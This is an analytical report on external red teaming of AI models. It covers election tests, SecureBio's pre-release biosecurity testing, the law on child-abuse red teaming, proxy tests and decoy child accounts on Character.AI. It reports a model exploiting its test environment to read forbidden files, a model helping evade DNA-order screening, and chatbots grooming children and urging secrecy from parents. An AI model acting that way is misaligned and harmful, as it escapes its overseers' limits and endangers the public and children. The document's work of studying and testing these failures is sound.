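Elections are also where Anthropic has published enough to trace a finding from an expert's question to a retest. It had been testing Claude on elections since 2023, and Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes two concerns. The first is misinformation and bias, and the second is deliberate abuse, such as requests for voter suppression tactics. Anthropic later said it had run more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside policy experts, and it tested regularly ahead of elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union.

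One of the experts was Isabelle Frances-Wright, director of technology and society at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The questions on how voting works included which forms of identification Ohio accepts and how someone in Cape Town can register. Testers recorded the correct answer to each factual question and a preferred answer to each subjective one, and noted whether Claude refused or showed any other safeguard. They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements. It had no internet access, so its answers could not reflect rules that changed after its training.

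Anthropic and its partners drew up about ten fixes. Some had Claude give longer answers to sensitive questions, to leave room for context, and avoid personal "opinions" on controversial political topics. The two fixes with published results were simpler and had Claude mention its knowledge cutoff date and refer people to an authoritative source.

Experts could not ask enough questions for reliable measurements, so Anthropic showed a language model a handful of their questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. One set contained more than 700 questions about how elections work in the European Union. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged that 89% were generally relevant extensions of the experts' work.

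The 89% figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 64 questions, 57 of which were relevant. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 95%, so of 700 questions, between 40 and 150 may have been irrelevant. Anthropic acknowledges the noise and argues that the size of the set makes up for it. A bigger set does make the average steadier, but if the same method produces the extra questions, the share of irrelevant ones stays the same. A relevant question can also have a wrong stored answer, and the 89% does not measure how often the stored answers were right. Anthropic says it goes back to the outside experts or its own specialists when checking requires subject knowledge, which is sensible.

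To get Claude to mention its knowledge cutoff date, Anthropic added the date, August 2023, to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. In further training, the company rewarded Claude for recommending authoritative sources. It also added a website banner directing American users to the voter information service TurboVote and European users to the European Parliament's instructions.

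Anthropic then ran the automated questions again. For mentions of the cutoff date, it compared the older Claude 2, a research version of Claude 3 Opus without the system prompt, and the public version of Claude 3 Opus with it, and reported a 47.2% improvement. For referrals to authoritative sources, it compared Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus and reported a 10.4% improvement. Either figure could be a gain in percentage points or a relative gain.

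The first comparison is better because two of its three versions were the same generation of model, with and without the new instructions. The second is weaker because Claude 3 Opus differed from Claude 2 in many ways, and some of the gain may have come from those differences rather than from the reward for citing sources. Neither number measures whether voters got more correct answers, since a model can give its cutoff date and recommend an official website but still get the deadline wrong.

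It is also unclear how much the experts contributed to the improvement. They found errors that someone without knowledge of election rules could have missed, and the automated questions were modeled on theirs. But an engineer might well have thought of telling the model to say when its knowledge ends without their help. Anthropic would have needed a second team of general testers working on the same model to measure the experts' contribution, and it reports no such comparison. It did release some of the automated tests for other developers to reuse.

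Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 test requests modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. For Opus 4.7, 300 harmful requests without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for requests of that kind. Both models did worse in longer simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence campaigns, where Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. That gap is a good reason not to rely on single questions. The system card for Claude Opus 5 later introduced more multi-turn election tests, on which, according to Anthropic, the model had fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

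Claude can now search the web, which is probably a better remedy for the outdated knowledge found in the earliest expert tests than a warning about a cutoff date. On more than 600 questions about the American midterms, Opus 4.7 started a search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Like the 2024 figures, these rates measure whether the model took a helpful step, not whether the voter ended up with the right information.

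The update names three outside groups advising on a review of free expression, but none for the election tests. Anthropic may no longer need experts in every round, now that it has a stock of questions and a record of real conversations to draw on. It may also be using experts without saying so. A developer that stopped consulting election officials would save money, and its scores might not fall, because a fixed set of questions cannot detect problems that none of the questions cover.

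### Pay, secrecy and the care of testers

Both companies say that testers should be paid fairly, but neither gives a rate in its account of the work. Ahmad and colleagues include fair compensation among the steps that protect testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company works only with data work platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and follow its wellness standards, which it writes into its contracts. Those standards are for crowdworkers, and it is unclear whether they cover a specialist employed by a charity such as Thorn. The 2024 posts do not say whether Anthropic paid its partners. That omission makes the partners' independence harder to judge, because a tester who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise it.

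Secrecy is partly commercial, because testers often handle a product that competitors have not seen. It is also a safety measure, because offenders could use a tester's discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over who has access to such findings and careful disclosure. However, this secrecy can delay other developers from learning of a weakness that their own models may share.

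Developers can reduce this problem by sharing details privately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several already give many details of their tests to certain outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. The same paper argues that publishing results also lets third parties examine the methods and helps a young science develop. Private sharing provides some of these benefits to the few who receive the details, but not to election officials or child protection charities outside the arrangement.

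Testing can also hurt testers, who have to think like someone who wants to cause harm and then read or look at what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn of lost productivity and psychological harm, particularly for testers from marginalised groups. They recommend fair pay, mental health support and informed consent, which means people know what they may see before they agree to take part. They don't report how many of OpenAI's testers have used such support or whether it helped.

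The 2022 crowdworkers could protect themselves by choosing subjects they found tolerable. That is much harder for specialists, who are usually recruited to work on the worst material. Automation may help more. Ahmad and colleagues expect improved automated methods to reduce the time people spend reviewing undesirable content, and a grader that reliably sorts out the obvious cases would spare people from reading thousands of them. Experts would still have to review the ambiguous cases, so a developer that automates most of the work might need fewer people but expose each of them to a higher concentration of disturbing material.

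### What developers disclose about current models

The 2024 accounts describe models that the developers have since replaced. The main sources on current practice are system cards and similar reports, which contain more about outside testing for weapons risks than for risks to elections or child safety.

The best recent example is the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which had less than three weeks to test the model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later, on November 17.

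SecureBio tested versions of the model that closely match the types of access in OpenAI's 2024 paper. One had no biological safeguards, one had the filters switched off but the model's own training intact, and others had the full protections of the released product. SecureBio's staff ran benchmarks, and its virologists also questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

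The important finding was that, with its filters off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a SecureBio test of whether a model will help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier OpenAI models, tested before release with their filters off, had refused every such request. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this only a partial protection because the help could still apply to a harmful sequence. After the preliminary report, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests. Versions with the full protections had blocked every request throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

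This is unusually direct evidence that outside testing changed a model before release. SecureBio reported a specific fault, OpenAI sent a new version, and SecureBio confirmed the result on the same test. It is harder to say how well the fix works on requests outside that test. The fault might not have reached the public even without SecureBio's report, because the drop from 100% was so large that OpenAI's own staff might have noticed it in the remaining three weeks.

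SecureBio also works with OpenAI's competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included long virology tasks developed jointly with SecureBio. It's useful for one organisation to examine several companies' models because it can compare them, as SecureBio did with the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude models. But if that organisation misjudges the threat, its mistake could affect more than one developer's safety case.

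OpenAI organises its documents mainly by type of risk. The biology headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe the purpose of the evaluations, such as assessing "High" or "Critical" capabilities, but not who carried them out. Headings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) do name two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Their evaluations covered whether the model behaves as intended and how well people can monitor it. A child protection analyst or an election official would have little to contribute on those subjects.

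Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos is available only to organisations that apply (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Outside testers therefore need to specify which one they examined. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists a section on the model's capabilities from METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own.

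According to the card for the preceding version, 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without training to avoid harm, and used their results in its risk assessments and its decision to launch. The card's summary names METR, whose findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. It also reports that an outside partner, which it does not name, saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident, but other researchers cannot easily ask an unnamed partner for its account.

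Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) makes outside testing more prominent in its table of contents. The report assesses three kinds of misuse (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and has a heading for "Independent External Safety Testing" under each, but the headings do not name the testers. Manipulation is the most relevant of the three to elections, although a test of whether a model can change people's beliefs is unlikely to catch it giving the wrong polling date. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy behind these assessments, provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google considerable discretion wherever no law requires such involvement.

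Child safety is the hardest of the three areas to trace. It isn't one of the three kinds of misuse in Google's report. Anthropic's 5.1 card has sections on child safety and election integrity, but its headings mark external testing only for other subjects, including autonomy, cybersecurity and attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Headings can miss outside work, since a company can credit a partner in the text or consult one without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, an undated page, still lists policy vulnerability testing with external experts as a company practice. The outside organisations it names for additional testing are METR and the British and American government institutes, none of which specialises in protecting children.

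## What the law allows when testing for child sexual abuse material

Some child safety testing could be illegal. Few companies talk publicly about red teaming for CSAM, possibly because they fear the legal consequences, according to Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

Red teamers usually ask a model for something it should refuse. If they get it, they save the output, show it to engineers and use it to check the repair. With sexual images of children, each of those steps could be an offence. In the United States, someone who prompts a model for such an image is technically requesting the production of child pornography, the term federal statutes still use, and then possesses whatever the model returns. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, explained this to Hendrix (2026) in the interview *The Policy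 Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*. Sending the image to a colleague might count as distribution. Good intentions may persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but they do not make the conduct lawful.

Benchmarks face the same obstacle. Kale and colleagues point out that no standard set of CSAM exists for evaluating models, because researchers cannot legally access the material. A tester can also break the law by accident, since image generators sometimes produce explicit material that nobody asked for. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that British testers faced this risk too.

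The legal difficulty is greatest with images and video, where Pfefferkorn considers a company's liability much clearer than in text conversations. Testers therefore probably have more freedom with text, such as when checking whether a chatbot would help someone groom a child.

### Images of children who do not exist

In the United States, generating sexual images of children in a test may be illegal even if the images depict no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers wholly virtual images of this kind unless they are obscene. A separate federal law bans obscene ones, and Pfefferkorn told Hendrix she had seen the Justice Department use it in at least half a dozen cases involving AI images of invented children. Using a computer to turn a picture of an identifiable child into CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years, and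 the appeals courts that have considered such images have generally found that the First Amendment does not protect them.

In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects people who keep obscene material in their own homes. Prosecutors alleged that Anderegg, a software engineer, had made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, and had sent some to a minor. The government conceded that the images showed no real child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor were not part of the appeal and still stand. The judges had concerns about applying such old precedents to modern AI but said that only the Supreme Court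 could change them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court should clarify the law.

The ruling gives testers little protection. It protects possession at home, whereas a company's staff would generate the images at work and show them to colleagues. It also depended on the government's concession that no real child appeared, and a tester cannot know in advance whether a model will reproduce a face from its training data. A company might argue that an image made in a safety test has scientific value and is therefore not obscene, but it might have to do so in court, with an employee facing prison if the argument failed.

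### Who may hold, train on or generate the material

Kale and colleagues describe what four groups may do under American law. Their summary covers hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a known image without having a copy of it.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
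| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The limited cases mostly concern detection. A company may sometimes be able to convert CSAM found on its own platform into numerical data and use that to train software that recognises similar images. To access the images directly, it would have to work with the police or a hotline, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from American technology companies. Hotlines can give restricted access to organisations that build detection tools.

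Only the police are allowed to run the most direct test of an image generator, and Kale and colleagues warn that police forces may lack the money or technical expertise. They could in principle work with the developer, which has the expertise and the model, though this would be slow. Thorn already depends on partners when it builds detection software, and its engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that his team has to wait for feedback from organisations authorised to store and review the images. Similar delays would be hard to fit into testing before release, when outside experts such as SecureBio may have only weeks.

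### What the Stanford interviews found

The main evidence that the law affects developers' behaviour comes from a 2025 study by Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the team interviewed 52 people, analysed documents from four public school districts and coded state legislation. The interviewees included educators, platform staff, law enforcement officers, legislators and victims. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says the interviews took place between mid-2024 and early 2025.

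The study found that legal risk was hindering CSAM red teaming at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn later said that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and that companies feared prosecution and bad publicity. Citing the study, Kale and colleagues report that some developers avoid such testing entirely, while others use proxy tests.

This is good evidence that the fear exists, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. The study covered several groups and also examined how schools deal with "nudify" apps, so the finding about red teaming must rest on only some of the 52 interviews. Companies also have a reason to emphasise legal risk, because it is a more respectable explanation for skipping a test than cost or lack of interest. Interviews cannot show how much safer the models would have been if developers had felt free to test them.

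Thorn's experience makes the finding more convincing because the organisation exists to protect children. Rust-Smith said Thorn would like to do more red teaming but holds back because it is so unclear which parts are legally risky. If a specialist charity holds back for this reason, a cautious company lawyer could easily advise the company to do the same.

Civitai, Meta, Microsoft and other companies nevertheless committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-made CSAM. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. The video company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible". That limit is sensible, but the law is unclear, so two companies could make the same promise and run very different tests.

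### Proposals for an American safe harbour

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute that would let companies red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She suggests keeping it as short as the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to preserve their reports to NCMEC for a year. That law passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. A testing bill might be harder to pass, because some people in Congress see legal protection for AI companies as a favour to Big Tech.

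The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing an assurance that it will not prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against computer hacking. Before then, researchers who found a weakness had reason to keep quiet about it. A later administration could withdraw such an assurance, though. It could also revoke an executive order, just as President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The conduct would also still be illegal, so a promise not to prosecute might not satisfy an employee who could be charged over the images after the next election. The department could make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work on a large scale.

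States can create exceptions to their own laws, as Arkansas has done for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. But a tester who follows Arkansas law could still commit a crime under stricter federal laws. A federal safe harbour might not protect testers from state charges unless Congress wrote it to do so.

Any of these protections could attract offenders who pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn proposes covering only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude someone who makes images at home and claims to be doing research. It would not stop an offender from getting a job at an AI company, so employers would still need to vet staff and monitor their work. Each company would also control who examines its product. A charity or university that wanted to test a model without the developer's consent would get no protection, although its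 findings would be more independent. Kale and colleagues propose secure testing by "vetted institutions", which could include such outsiders, but someone would have to vet them.

Congress does not appear to have adopted any of these ideas. Testers had no federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers for a lawful way to test in July 2026. The proposed PROACTIV AI Data Act concerns training data. Removing abuse images from that data is worthwhile, but it does not show what the finished model can produce, because a model may combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a report from someone depicted without consent. It helps victims after the images exist but does not make testing lawful.

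### Britain's testing defence

Britain has created the legal basis for a defence that only approved testers could use. The Home Office acknowledged in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies either could not lawfully test whether AI could produce CSAM or faced significant legal risk if they did. The original bill would have allowed authorised tests only to investigate image generators built for abuse. In November 2025 the government replaced that provision with one that also covers mainstream AI products, and the new provision became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

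The Act protects testers only through regulations, which section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to make. These regulations can create the defence, but only for people the minister authorises. Testing can be done to investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, which would suit an examination of software used by offenders. It can also be done to find out whether a tool could create such material, which a developer would want to know before releasing a model.

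Section 112 lists the offences the defence can apply to. They include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, and possessing written guidance on abusing them. The list also covers extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists, and both administrations wanted the defence to apply there, according to the minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The minister can amend the lists if the criminal law changes.

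The Act does not specify who the testers will be. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says they could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The government's memorandum adds that the minister could authorise staff in the Home Office or other departments. The wording is broad enough to allow universities and specialist testing firms, but each would need approval.

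Approval may come with conditions, and the regulations can allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can also require testers to pay fees to cover the cost of running the scheme, which might matter to a small charity but would hardly affect a large developer. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to set up a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support researchers' wellbeing.

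Testers who break a condition could face a new criminal offence with a maximum penalty of a fine. The regulations will also need to make clear whether these testers lose the defence altogether. If they do, a record-keeping mistake could expose them to the much heavier penalties for making or possessing CSAM, and cautious companies might decide that authorisation is not worth the risk.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It has its own defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and anyone who can prove they acted to prevent or investigate crime. A safety tester might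 be able to use the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove it after being charged. Authorisation under section 111 would be more useful because the tester would have it before starting work.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they become law, although the minister can then authorise individual testers without a vote. The minister must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish administrations on matters within their powers. The defence protects nobody until the government makes regulations. The power to do so took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government did not appear to have made any by early December. The offence of possessing or supplying an image generator had not taken effect by August 2026.

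Britain's approach addresses the fear of impostors more directly than Pfefferkorn's proposal, because the state decides who may test. It could also allow a charity to test a product whose developer would never have hired it. But it is slower, because a developer must wait for regulations and then for approval before testing a model, and may have to apply again if its methods change.

### The case for making testing compulsory

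The British defence permits testing without requiring it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. She argued that child safety should be part of how companies design their products. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that other campaigners also wanted the government to go further. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), chief executive Kerry Smith called for safety by design as a "non-negotiable standard".

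A voluntary scheme will mainly attract developers that already care about the problem, and their products are probably not the ones that most need testing. A legal duty to test would also cover the others. It would remove the competitive disadvantage that careful companies face when they pay for testing, and may delay a launch, while their rivals do neither.

There are practical reasons to delay the duty, but they don't justify keeping testing voluntary permanently. Until the regulations exist, the duty could require companies to commit a crime. After that, there would need to be enough authorised testers to examine every model the duty covered. Parliament would also need to say what counts as passing, including how hard a tester must try.

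Compulsory testing would also do less to prevent misuse of models that people can download. Many AI-made abuse images come from open-source models, some of which offenders adapt on their own computers. Even if a developer tested such a model thoroughly before release, someone could still retrain it on abuse images afterwards. The separate British offence for tools made or adapted to produce CSAM is better suited to that problem.

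### Was the law what stopped xAI?

The case for a safe harbour assumes that companies want to test their models and that the law hinders them. The scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in the winter of 2025–26 gives reason to doubt that assumption for at least one large developer.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of people to show them in bikinis. Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to get such edits in one ten-minute period, and Grok complied with about one in five, according to Hendrix. It also produced sexualised images of children, including one on 28 December of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Grok's account later posted an apology in response to a user's prompt, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI thought. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy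 Media Lies".

xAI could have found the basic fault without breaking any law on CSAM. Staff could have uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to put them in bikinis. If Grok did so, the company would have known that it could sexualise pictures of clothed people, and could have blocked that kind of edit for everyone. This test would not have shown exactly what Grok would do with a picture of a child, but it would have given the company good reason to act before anyone tried.

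xAI also had earlier warnings. Pfefferkorn recalled a Business Insider report from months before, in which about a dozen people who worked on training the chatbot described many user requests for AI-made CSAM. By mid-January, an international outcry had forced Musk to restrict Grok and some countries had banned it, according to a summary of a PBS interview in Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. The restrictions came within weeks and without a new American safe harbour. xAI could therefore have imposed them earlier, and its failure to do so looks more like a matter of priorities than of law.

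Pfefferkorn used the episode to renew her call for reform in a New York Times opinion article, summarised by Newser. She pointed out that the Justice Department had protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and urged Congress not to wait as long this time. She also accepted that companies like xAI could do more. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about her article, agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer.

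The doubt is justified, but xAI is a poor basis for judging the whole industry. Pfefferkorn considered the company a possible outlier among the larger platforms, most of which are more cautious about legal and public relations risks. Thorn clearly wants to test and still holds back. A safe harbour would help organisations like Thorn and remove a legal excuse for companies that have neglected testing, but it would not make those companies start. The Grok episode therefore supports compulsory testing at least as strongly as it supports a safe harbour.

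### What the published counts include

Arguments for changing the law often begin with a steep rise in reports of AI-made CSAM. The published totals range from a few hundred to more than a million, partly because they measure different things.

The largest figures come from NCMEC. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–24. NBC News' *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* cites over a million reports "tied to" AI-made CSAM in nine months. Neither source explains what qualifies as a report. A report could in principle be an image someone generated, a request a model refused, or an old photograph of abuse a company found in its training data. These call for different responses, and only the first shows that a model's safeguards failed. The more than sixtyfold rise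 may reflect changes in what companies look for and report as well as more offending.

The NCMEC figures could also miss some AI images. The Stanford study found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically checking whether AI made it, which leaves NCMEC and the police to find out. Frontline staff at the platforms believed that AI-made material was still uncommon there. They may have been right in 2024 and early 2025, but it is hard to estimate how common such images are without routinely checking for them.

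The Internet Watch Foundation's numbers are much smaller, and its analysts assess the material themselves. Digital Watch put the foundation's AI-related cases at 426 for 2025 up to November, compared with 199 in 2024. The foundation itself reported 8,029 AI-made images and videos showing realistic abuse for the whole of 2025. The two figures for 2025 are compatible if a single case can contain many images.

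The 8,029 figure is harder to reconcile with the total of 4,512 that Pandey reported for 2025. The smaller number may exclude videos. According to the British government's factsheet, the foundation identified 3,443 AI-made videos that year. Subtracting them from 8,029 leaves 4,586, which is close to Pandey's figure but not identical. If so, the 40% rise in Pandey's headline covers only still images.

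The factsheet also reports a 26,385% increase in videos. That implies there were only 13 videos in 2024, so the percentage makes the growth sound larger than the counts do, although 3,443 videos in a year is still serious. AI-related cases were a small share of the 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material that the foundation confirmed in 2025.

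## How child safety is tested within those limits

Most developers and charities cannot lawfully ask a model for an abuse image, so they use indirect tests. Some test how a model handles child abuse in text. Some use a harmless image that poses a similar technical problem, and others talk to public chatbots through accounts set up to look like children's. None of these methods directly measures whether an image generator will produce CSAM.

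### Text tests written with specialists

A model can harm children without producing an image, for example by helping an adult groom or blackmail a child. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the fuller recent accounts of testing for this. The AI company Reflection published the report in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection limited its testing for child sexual abuse to text that it could lawfully use for red teaming.

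The company wrote its test requests with specialists in child safety and in stress-testing models. Some requests concerned grooming, sexual blackmail, trafficking, or writing that sexualises children or makes abuse seem normal. Others were innocent, such as a person disclosing abuse or a parent asking how to recognise grooming. Reflection also covered non-sexual harms such as abusive discipline. It used single questions and longer conversations, some written by people and others generated by software.

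The innocent requests matter because a model that refused to discuss child abuse at all would do well on a test of refusals but would not help the people who most need it. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who had experienced a sexual interaction online were twice as likely to ask an AI chatbot for help as those who had been bullied online. A child describing what an adult wanted may use many of the same words as an offender, and a model that confuses the two could leave the child without help.

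Reflection published no scores for its tests on child sexual abuse, but it did publish scores for a separate set of tests that includes a category for non-sexual harm to children. Each category has 100 conversations written by people, and an AI judge classifies the model's replies. Beam refused or redirected 87.5% of the harmful requests in the child harm category, compared with 88.5% for Muse Glimmer and 43.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Based on the numbers of conversations and turns, the category has between 70 and 150 harmful requests. With a sample that size, the one-point gap between Beam and Muse Glimmer is too small to show a real difference, while Beam's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

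Any attempt to answer a harmful request counts as a failure, even if the answer is vague. Offering safety resources instead of answering a harmless question also counts as a failure. Across all 15 categories of harm, Beam complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of legitimate but sensitive ones. A parent's question about grooming could easily fall into the sensitive group. The breakdown by category covers only harmful requests, so the compliance rate for parents and victims may be higher or lower than 70.8%.

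### Harmless stand-ins for illegal images

Text tests reveal little about image generators, which may combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. One defence is to leave one of the two out of the training data. Child safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. Checking directly whether this works would mean trying to produce abuse images. A proxy test replaces the sexual element with something innocent and checks whether the model can combine that with a child.

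In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in collections of captioned images. The best method found 94% of the children. Developers often train image generators on billions of images, so the 6% it missed could amount to millions of pictures.

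The researchers then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered collections and asked people to judge whether the results showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to obtain, and the children in them tended to look older. It also made the models worse at some innocent subjects, such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to models that companies keep on their own servers, and none to models that people can download and alter.

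Kale and colleagues ran a smaller proxy test with pictures of faces. They trained models on some people with blonde hair and others with glasses, but nobody with both. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses. This rules out the simplest explanation for the other result, that the filter had missed a few children who were wearing glasses. The models could combine the two features only after enough training data, so very thorough filtering might still help. Kale and colleagues leave open how thorough it must be, and ask whether removing even 99.9% of the material would be enough.

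It is uncertain how well the glasses proxy predicts the real case. Glasses are a small object that many children wear in ordinary photographs, while sexual content changes the whole picture. A developer may also have removed much of the adult pornography from its training data, which would leave the model with less to combine. Both differences suggest that the proxy could exaggerate the danger, but it could also understate the danger, since real offenders may be more persistent than researchers and can share what they learn. Success is also easier to judge in the proxy test, because anyone can see whether a child is wearing glasses, while Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define what an offender would count as success.

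Proxy tests are therefore better at exposing a weak defence than at showing that a model is safe. If a filter cannot stop a model from drawing a child in glasses, the developer should not rely on the filter to stop anything worse. But a model that does not draw the child in glasses might still produce CSAM, especially if the developer knew about the test and tuned the model to pass it.

Police in the United States, or Britain's authorised testers once there are any, could check the proxy by running it and the real test on the same models. If the results matched closely across several models, other testers could use the proxy with more confidence, and fewer people would have to see the real material.

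Both experiments examined training data, which is only one layer of protection. A commercial image generator may also have filters that check requests and finished pictures. Proxy tests can cover those filters too. For example, xAI could have tested Grok with photographs of its own staff. Such a test would show more about the product the public uses but less about what the underlying model has learned.

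### Public chatbots and accounts set up as children's

Child safety organisations can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission by posing as children. Much of the public evidence about chatbots and children comes from these tests, some of which cover self-harm or violence rather than sexual abuse.

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, is the most detailed report on sexual harm. It examined Character.AI, where users create chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters and other people. Adult researchers posed as five fictional children aged 12 to 15, whom they based on advice from parents and online safety experts and on records of real children's conversations with the service. They chose ten popular bots for each child and talked to each bot for 15 minutes. They then held longer conversations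 with the 26 bots that offered ideas and asked questions of their own.

In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful responses. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, and the rest as violence, mental health risks, or racism and hate speech. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped devise the categories. Bots with adult personas flirted with the supposed children, simulated sexual acts and in several cases told them to hide the relationship from their parents.

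These results are strong evidence that Character.AI's protections for teenagers could fail badly. The researchers registered the accounts as children's and also stated an age early in each conversation, so the bots had two indications of the user's age. ParentsTogether Action published full transcripts, so other people can check its judgements. The results are much weaker evidence of how often a typical child would see harmful responses, because the researchers dropped the less engaging bots and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They also counted harmful responses without giving the total number of responses, so readers cannot work out a failure rate.

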